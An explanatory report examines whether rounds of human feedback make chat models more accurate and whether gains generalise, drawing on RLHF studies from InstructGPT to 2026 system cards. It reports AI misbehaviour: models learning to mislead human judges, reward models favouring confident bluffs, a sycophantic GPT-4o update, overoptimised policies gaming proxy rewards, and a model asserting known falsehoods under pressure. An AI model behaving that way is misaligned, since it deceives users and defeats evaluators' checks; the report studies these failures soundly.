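# Does human feedback make generative models more accurate over time, and do the gains generalise?

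## How human feedback trains a generative model, and how accuracy is measured

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of existing work. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of web pages. This training does not make the model truthful or helpful, and nobody can write a formula for most of the qualities people want in an answer, so developers also use human feedback. In the broad sense, this is any human judgement of a model's output that developers use to train it, such as a choice between two answers, a rating, a correction or a thumbs-up. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to score well on a reward learned from these judgements.

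Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and then on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI extended it to a wide range of written instructions. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT, and their training method was the accepted one around the time ChatGPT came out.

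Popular accounts promise that continued feedback will keep making models more accurate. An explainer by Coursera, the online-course company, says that as people "continue to provide feedback, generative AI learns to produce more accurate outputs". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) tells users that sharing their content helps its models "become more accurate". OpenAI's claim covers whole conversations as well as ratings, so it could be true even if the ratings contributed nothing.

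The claim is that accuracy and consistency rise over successive rounds of feedback, and that these gains carry over to inputs nobody rated. Lambert (2025) makes a version of the second claim in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. He also describes preference training as largely a matter of style. If so, a model's style might carry over to new topics without its answers becoming more accurate, so a test has to measure accuracy separately from style.

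### The training loop

Before using any comparisons, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a set covering about 13,000 prompts. The resulting generative model is called the policy, and all later training adjusts it.

The policy then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one or ranks them all. Lambert explains that feedback takes this form because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. He cautions that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives, and that two wrong answers still make a usable comparison.

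People cannot read every answer that the policy produces in training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, derives it in a few steps. Suppose each answer has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the two strengths:

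P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A neural network naturally outputs numbers that may be negative, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the answer's score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimising

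loss = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every answer changes nothing, and no particular score separates right answers from wrong ones. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It gives each answer one score, whoever is judging. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people differ in what they want from these systems and that some of their judgements change from one occasion to the next.

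Next the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, without any human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. The objective, as Lambert writes it, has a penalty attached:

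maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r(x, y) the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. E stands for the average over the policy's own answers. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the policy than under the starting model. If an answer has become ten times as likely, the penalty is β × 2.3 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to raise its score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001 by default, so the penalty for the same tenfold change would be only 0.00023 points.

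Neither term of the objective measures whether an answer is true. The objective favours true answers only to the extent that people preferred them and the reward model learned that preference.

Developers repeat the cycle because the reward model was trained on comparisons between the old policy's answers, and training moves the new policy away from these. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) attributes reward models' inaccurate values for inputs outside their training data to having very little feedback relative to the range of possible text. The policy's score can then keep rising after its answers stop improving, which researchers call overoptimisation.

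Iterated RLHF is the usual remedy. In each round, the latest policy generates new pairs of answers, people judge them, and developers retrain the reward model and then the policy. Wolf and colleagues describe three choices developers face in this process. They can fit the new reward model to the newest judgements alone, to all judgements so far or to a sample from every round. They can optimise the policy against the latest reward model or an average of several. They can start each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model, the last round's policy or a blend of the two.

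Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the comparison and training steps "can be iterated continuously". But most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from policies already trained with RLHF. Their results are therefore good evidence of what one pass of feedback does, but much weaker evidence of what a fifth or tenth pass would add.

### Annotators and users

The judgements come from two groups. The first is annotators, whom developers recruit to rate outputs. They follow detailed written instructions, often using a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice between A and B before training. According to Lambert, a typical contract might run for six weeks, with a batch of data arriving each week. The early batches serve to calibrate the work, and developers often throw away a good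 part of that data. The buyer hopes to see the model visibly improving by the fourth or fifth batch.

User feedback comes from people using the system for their own purposes. Some chat products occasionally show users two answers and let them pick the better one, while others offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Developers may use these reactions to train future models or only to compare models, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

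OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users and human trainers as separate sources of training information. The distinction matters because a developer can tell trainers to check facts and pay them for the time it takes, whereas users usually don't know the answers to the questions they ask. Users have a real need and know whether the reply met it, but their thumbs-up often shows only that the reply looked right. Users also select themselves, because individuals can opt out of training on their ChatGPT conversations and OpenAI excludes business customers' data unless they opt in.

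Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers. A different rater would have less reason to reward sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. But it is hard to use a separate rater in a live conversation, and when feedback comes from users, the person rating an answer nearly always wrote the prompt.

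### Preference, approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three meanings of "reward": what developers truly want, such as a correct answer; the rating a person gives, usually under time pressure; and the automatic score that training optimises, which imitates the ratings and inherits their weaknesses. In studies of overoptimisation, the score used in training is the proxy reward, and the more trusted score that researchers use to check it is the gold reward. A gold reward may itself be a model of human preference, so it can rise without answers becoming more correct.

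Most published gains from human feedback are win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. In the InstructGPT tests, labelers preferred the largest version to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus three points. A win rate depends on the opponent, and it does not measure how often the winning answer was right, because judges may be choosing the less wrong of two wrong answers.

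Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2023) gave judges correct answers alongside answers with deliberate factual errors. Human judges ranked the standard correct answers first overall, but the crowd workers did little fact-checking, so models with factual errors ended up with similar ratings. Every group of judges favoured longer texts, experts least and the language model GPT-4 most. GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with several major errors to a short correct one, even after detecting the errors.

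Tone has a similar effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used instructions to make a model's answers more or less assertive. The factual errors that crowd workers reported depended strongly on how assertive an answer sounded, but their judgements of relevance and formatting did not.

Those two results are three years old and concern older models, but the problem has since spread to the automatic judges that now produce many win rates. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and language-model judges with people, using answers altered to carry a particular trait. The reward models' preferences differed from people's on every trait. The gap was smallest for structured formatting, where it was still about 15%. The language-model judges favoured the altered answers more than people did, especially vague and sycophantic ones. Win rates from such judges therefore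 track correctness even less closely than win rates from people.

Correctness is the share of outputs that are right by a standard independent of the person rating them. Wen and colleagues used two such standards. For questions about long passages, the right answer was the one that three to five readers had settled on without a time limit. For programming problems, a solution counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. Persuasive wording does not raise a score measured this way, but the method works only where answers can be checked, which excludes much of what people ask chat assistants. It also covers only the part of the output that is checked, so a model that picks the right option but defends it with an invented quotation gets full marks. Where there are only two options, a model that guesses scores 50% on average.

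When there is an answer key, researchers can compare people's judgements with it. In such a test, approval is the share of all outputs that judges accept as correct, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. A hypothetical example shows why both measures are needed. Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions before and after feedback training, and human judges accept or reject each answer without seeing the key.

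| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 of 200 (50%) | 102 of 200 (51%) |
| Correct answers that judges accept | 80 | 84 |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 40 | 60 |
| Approval | 120 of 200 (60%) | 144 of 200 (72%) |
| False positive rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 98 (61%) |

Approval rises by twelve points and accuracy by one. Of the 24 additional accepted answers, 20 are wrong. A user who relies on accepted answers is worse off, because the share that are correct falls from 67% (80 of 120) to 58% (84 of 144). A developer who looked only at approval would report a clear success. Even the one-point gain in accuracy may be due to chance, because with 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error of each score is about 3.5 points.

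The false positive rate leaves out correct answers that judges wrongly reject, so Wen and colleagues also report an evaluation error rate, the share of judgements that are mistaken in either direction. In the invented example, that rate rises from 30% to 39%. The false positive rate also varies with how long judges have and what tools they may use. In addition, the model may get different questions wrong before and after training, and some questions have more tempting mistakes than others. To remove that difference, Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

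### Hallucination, calibration and consistency

A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that contain made-up information. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input, and found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. The rate does not count omissions or bad reasoning, and a model can lower it by claiming less. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* reports that when a model was instructed to be less assertive, its outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be false, and refusal errors rose from 3.5% to 24%.

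Calibration is how closely a model's confidence, stated in words or implied by its internal probabilities, matches how often it is right. To compute a calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the gap is 20 points. A model that guesses on two-option questions and always reports 50% confidence has almost no calibration error, even if it knows none of the answers. Higher accuracy does not guarantee a lower calibration error either, since confidence may rise faster than accuracy.

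Consistency is whether a model gives the same answer to the same question, and there are four ways to vary the conditions:

- across samples, by asking the identical question several times. OpenAI tells users to expect some variation here, because the model chooses among plausible next words partly at random;
- across rewordings, by changing the phrasing and keeping the meaning;
- under pushback, by having the user object to the answer or express doubt;
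- across versions, by putting the question to the model before and after an update.

A model can be consistent and wrong. For example, it might name Sydney as the capital of Australia every time, however the question is phrased and however often the user objects. A model should keep its answer under pushback only if that answer was right, so a useful test counts how often it abandons correct answers separately from how often it corrects wrong ones.

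Consistency across versions needs the same treatment, because a model cannot improve without changing some answers. The gain from 100 to 102 in the invented example could mean that the update corrected two wrong answers and changed no others, or that it corrected 22 and made 20 right answers wrong, leaving anyone who relied on those 20 worse off.

### What a fair test over time needs

A fair comparison between training rounds uses the same questions each time and keeps them out of the training data. Otherwise, scores may change because the new questions are easier or because the model has memorised answers to the old ones. Wen and colleagues did not tell their evaluators which version of the model had produced an answer, and they let nobody see the same question twice, since a person may judge better the second time. Smaller gains take more questions to detect. For a score near 50%, reducing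 the standard error to one percentage point takes about 2,500 questions.

A control without feedback is harder to arrange and more often missing. Human feedback is now only one part of training. In Lambert's account of Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, developers trained the model on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person checks the answer. The preference stage mainly raised scores on chat leaderboards, though it also improved other skills. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, and some recipes train separate specialists and merge them into one model. Greater accuracy in a new release is therefore not by itself evidence that human feedback caused the improvement.

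The control should start from the same model and receive the same amount of training, but without the new human judgements. For iterated RLHF, one natural design is to keep training a second copy of the policy against the reward model from the first round. If both copies improve equally, the improvement came from the additional training rather than the new judgements.

Several rounds of feedback are necessary because a single before-and-after comparison can't show the long-run trend. After an initial gain, accuracy might keep climbing steadily, level off, or fall back. The starting model and the model after each round each need a score.

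To test whether gains generalise, researchers need out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in topic, task, language, format or source from the prompts and outputs that people judged (the annotated distribution). The generalisation gap is the score on familiar inputs minus the score on out-of-distribution inputs. A model that scores 60% on both sets has no gap, but it is less accurate on both than a model that scores 90% and 80%. The unfamiliar set may also have been harder from the start, so researchers need to measure the gap before training as well as after. The gap can also narrow because the score on familiar inputs fell, which is not an improvement.

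Researchers also have to specify what is new about the test inputs. Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They also had a second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, judge the outputs. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Using new customers and new labelers is a real safeguard against memorising individuals, but the prompts still came from the same service and the same mix of uses. For inputs that were rare in training, such as questions about computer code or instructions in other languages, the InstructGPT team probed the model by hand. They found the results promising but did not measure a rate that could be used to calculate a gap.

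## Chat assistants from 2022 to 2026: accuracy over rounds of preference training

Most public figures on the accuracy of chat assistants come from the companies that build them. The reports from 2022 and 2023 are unusually informative because in several the developer tested the same model before and after preference training. Reports from 2026 mostly compare one release with the next, and so much else now changes between releases that the effect of human feedback is hard to isolate.

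### InstructGPT

Besides finding that made-up information roughly halved in summaries and similar tasks, Ouyang and colleagues tested general knowledge with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted the answers that were both truthful and informative. In the introduction they write that InstructGPT gave such answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". The benchmark's automatic metrics may explain the difference. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that these metrics overstated the gains. The wording in the results section is safer to rely on because it is based on human grading.

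When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often confidently stated falsehoods. InstructGPT's caution is useful to users, but such caution can raise a truthfulness score even if the model has learned no new facts.

The comparison with GPT-3 also spans two stages of training, first imitation of contractors' answers and then RLHF. Chip Huyen pointed out in her explainer *RLHF* (2023) that, in the InstructGPT team's own chart, the model trained only by imitation made up less material than the finished InstructGPT. On that measure, imitation produced all of the improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF reversed some of it.

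Some of the remaining mistakes probably came from the ratings. OpenAI had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", and the model learned to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It also accepted false premises, and gave several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

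After RLHF, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests with an answer key, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation from French, even though labelers preferred its answers. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reduced but did not eliminate these drops, and it did not lower labelers' preference for the model.

The gains in preference carried over to new labelers who compared the outputs. The team also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. So the reward models had learned preferences that labelers shared, though not necessarily a preference for accuracy.

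### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected new human comparisons and retrained its assistant roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked with the assistant and at each turn picked the more "helpful and honest" of two replies. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Each time, the team retrained on the old and new comparisons together. Because RLHF narrows the range of things a model says, they deployed several versions at once to keep the replies varied.

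Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting "online" models to models trained on the original, fixed set of comparisons. But the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies and another on the same number, split evenly between early replies, replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the online models. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

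Few later reports include a control this good. It shows that judgements of a better model's replies improve a model more than an equal number of judgements of a worse model's. But the experiment measured only preference, not accuracy, and it compared two bodies of data, so it can't show whether a tenth week of feedback added as much as a second.

The final reward model's preferences matched those of crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% from the best-of-several replies and 67% from the online models. As replies improve, the differences between them become harder to detect, and Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further training once a policy scored well.

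The reward model was also least reliable for the high-scoring replies that the policy was being trained to produce. For ordinary replies, the difference between two scores accurately predicted how often the higher-scoring reply would win a comparison, but at high scores it did not. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training rated the policy higher than the independent one did. The weekly rounds were meant to counter this overoptimisation by supplying comparisons of high-scoring replies. Even so, crowdworkers' ratings of the online models did not match the reward model's predictions.

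The reward model's worst mistakes concerned honesty. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose correctly 86% of the time, but on three items it confidently preferred a polished, misleading reply to an admission of ignorance. In one, the question is how a US presidential election works. The better reply is "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer", and the worse one is a fluent account that gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's researchers wrote that account, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from models, which may explain the error. Still, a policy trained against such a reward model can score higher by bluffing than by admitting ignorance.

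Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, with larger gains in larger models. However, the models they tested had been trained on the fixed data, not in the weekly online rounds. The result is therefore evidence that one pass of feedback improves accuracy, while the only evidence for the online rounds is preference scores. The team did not expect RLHF to be the best route to honesty, noting that "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment".

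They also ran standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Small models got worse after RLHF. When given no worked examples, the two largest models, with about 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the versions with and without RLHF scored about the same. Feedback seems to have taught the large models to do without examples what they could already do once examples showed them the format. If it had added knowledge, the advantage should have remained when examples were given.

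### The five versions of Llama 2

Meta's openly released chat model went through more documented rounds than either. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, built on more than a million human comparisons collected in weekly batches. Through V4, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. For V5, Meta added reinforcement learning with PPO.

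Llama 2 chat's win rate against ChatGPT rose over successive versions and passed 50% after V3 on both helpfulness and safety, as judged by Meta's own reward models, which had also guided the training. When GPT-4 judged instead, the advantage shrank, though the final version still won more than 60% of the time. Human judges were less favourable still. On about 4,000 prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36% of the time and ChatGPT roughly a third of the time, and called the remaining 31.5% of comparisons ties.

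V3, which had learned only from samples produced by V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The rising average win rate did not reflect this loss. From then on, Meta included the best samples from all previous rounds, and it reports considerable improvement but gives no figures.

Touvron and colleagues compare truthfulness only between the starting model and the finished one. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50% to 64% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 33% to 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic classifier graded the answers, which is a reason for some caution given OpenAI's experience with automatic scores on the same benchmark. Without a score for each version, we can't tell whether the gain came early, late or from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded V1.

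### The same data with the opposite result

*More RLHF, More Trust*, an academic study by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), found that truthfulness fell. They trained four small open models, with between 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested each one before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. For preference training, they tried both PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured accuracy with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, where the model picks one of four or five options.

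Accuracy fell for every model. Li and colleagues report an average fall of 25% in the main text, but write in a figure caption that truthfulness "slightly decreases". The two descriptions are consistent if the 25% is relative. Li and colleagues do not say so, but another of their results suggests it. They report an average improvement of 31% at recognising immoral actions, based on an error rate that fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. The average drop is about 17.5 percentage points, which is 31% of the starting rate. If the 25% was calculated the same way, a model that began with 24% of TruthfulQA answers right would have ended with 18%.

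Random choice among four or five options gives a score of 20% to 25%. If small models score close to that, their results may depend as much on how they handle the multiple-choice format as on their factual knowledge.

Li and colleagues reached a different result from Anthropic even though they used Anthropic's published comparisons. Model size could explain the disagreement. Anthropic saw the benefit grow with model size, and the largest model Li and colleagues tested had about an eighth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but Anthropic's results are evidence against that for truthfulness.

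The training recipes also differed. Li and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the replies crowdworkers had chosen, and they attribute most of the lost accuracy to this step. Anthropic skipped it and applied reinforcement learning directly to a model fine-tuned only to behave as if prompted with a description of a helpful assistant. A chosen reply is only the better of two, and many came from Anthropic's early models, so a model trained to imitate them also learns their errors. In the preference stage, the model at least learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected replies.

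The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 improved a great deal, which complicates the explanation based on model size. But Meta trained its smaller models on answers that the much stronger 70-billion-parameter model had written and the reward model had selected, which may explain the improvement.

### GPT-4: more truthful answers, worse calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the clearest published comparison of one large model before and after human feedback. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but the two models have different base models, so feedback cannot explain the whole gain.

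Some of the feedback targeted factual errors. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, gathered further labelled comparisons, and trained its reward models on them. Human judgements could plausibly improve accuracy here, because users had already noticed the errors and the labellers knew what to look for.

However, RLHF barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pre-training. Both results can be true. A base model imitates the web, including its misconceptions, so it may repeat a popular myth when a question invites one, even if it could have given the right answer. Feedback can change which answer it gives. On an exam question about organic chemistry, the model may not be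 able to produce a better answer.

On a subset of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after post-training. The change in objective is a likely reason. Predicting the next word rewards a model for giving each possible continuation its true probability, while RLHF rewards it for producing whichever answer scores highest. A model that gives option B a 60% chance of being correct maximises its expected reward by always choosing B, and its probabilities then no longer reflect the 40% chance that B is wrong.

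### Answers that change between versions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the result that made headlines, GPT-4 correctly answered whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June.

In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "not prime", without checking any of the numbers. They argued that the update had mostly changed the model's default guess, and that a change in behaviour is not a loss of capability.

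In a revised version, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, though by less than first reported, from 84% in March to 51% in June, which is about chance level. GPT-3.5 rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's decline was partly because the June version tended to skip the step-by-step working that the prompt requested, which had helped the March version considerably. The model may still have been able to do the arithmetic but stopped doing it for that wording.

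The objection is stronger for computer code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the test treated as part of the program. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, about 70% of the June programs passed, more than in March. GPT-4 also did better in June on questions that required combining several facts.

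The distinction between behaviour and capability matters for the claim that feedback steadily improves models, although software that depended on the March format stopped working either way. The study shows that accuracy on a fixed prompt can rise or fall sharply between two versions three months apart. It can't show that human feedback was the cause, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed. In 2025, the company withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update and traced some of the sycophancy to its use of user feedback.

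### Why guessing pays

One explanation for persistent false answers is how developers score their models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Under this rule, a model never scores higher by admitting that it is unsure. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they surveyed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

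OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table give results for the same answers under two scoring rules.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, each error costs one point | −51 | −4 |

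By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini is slightly ahead. It also makes nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

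which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure should expect to lose one point by answering. Honest abstention becomes the best strategy below the threshold.

They also argue that a base model can't avoid some errors. A person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Post-training could teach it to decline those questions, but they say the way benchmarks are scored discourages developers from doing so.

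This claim rests on a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks. The researchers did not train models under both scoring rules to see how far behaviour changed. The argument is also about benchmarks, and human raters may score differently. OpenAI's labelers in 2022 rewarded humility enough to produce the hedging about pumpkins, but Anthropic's reward model scored a confident mistake higher than an honest "I don't know". Human feedback can push a model towards guessing or away from it, depending on what the raters reward.

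### The record in 2026

Recent releases are far more capable than any of these models, and their developers report fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the company's flagship, released in September, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier OpenAI model. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to repeat the flagged error.

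This test uses real questions, but the selection favours the newer model because the conversations were chosen for an earlier model's errors. A new model with the same overall accuracy would also make fewer errors on them if it tended to fail on different questions. How much this matters for Astra depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol. According to *Public evidence library*, OpenAI earlier claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the same kind of conversation, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal tests.

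On HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians' questions, OpenAI reports 64.7 points out of 100 for Astra and 60.5 for Sol. OpenAI subtracts points for long answers because they have more chances to meet the scoring criteria. Both models score 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, an easier set. The scores on both benchmarks reflect more than factual accuracy.

Accuracy has not improved steadily from one release to the next. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic's results are also mixed. It describes hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly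 lower net score. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often asserting things it knew to be false when instructed to and when the harm seemed low.

The trade-off between answering and abstaining that Kalai and colleagues described is still visible in recent models. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with 57% of answers right. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered 86% wrongly instead of declining, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on only 6%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave 12.1% wrong answers and 55.2% "Unsure" on a multilingual test of facts, which leaves about a third correct. The tests differ, so the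 figures do not rank the models, but they show that two leading developers had made very different choices about when a model should guess.

None of these improvements can be credited to human feedback alone. A new release usually has a new base model, and GPT-4's exam scores suggest that most factual knowledge comes from the base model. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to grading answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trains its models to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning in which answers to mathematics and programming problems can be checked automatically. A model that learns to check its own working on such problems may make fewer mistakes on other tasks, without any human judging its answers.

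AI feedback has also replaced some of the human judgements. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares two answers against written principles and its choices train the reward model. OpenAI used GPT-4 to supply part of the reward for GPT-4's own safety training. When a developer in 2026 reports a gain from preference training, some of the preferences may therefore have come from a model.

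## A simulation of four rounds of feedback

The developers of chat assistants did not publish an accuracy score for each round of feedback, and collecting enough human judgements to measure small changes is expensive. Researchers can avoid this expense by replacing human labelers with a large reward model. They treat its preferences as the truth and train smaller reward models on its choices. They can then score the policy at any point in training with both a small model, which gives the proxy reward, and the large one, which gives the gold reward.

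### Why the two rewards diverge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, used this method to study a single round of feedback. Its gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. As they optimised a policy against a proxy model, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

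They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself doesn't change, but the selected answers differ from its usual ones, with a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

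reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and the logarithms are natural. A larger α makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.1 in best-of-n sampling, the gain is d(1 − 0.1d).

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
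|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| about 2 × 10¹¹ | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. Nobody could sample enough answers to reach either point, so with these invented values a developer would see the gain level off but not fall. A weaker reward model has a larger β. If β were 0.2, the gain would peak at about 1,400 samples and the peak would be half as high.

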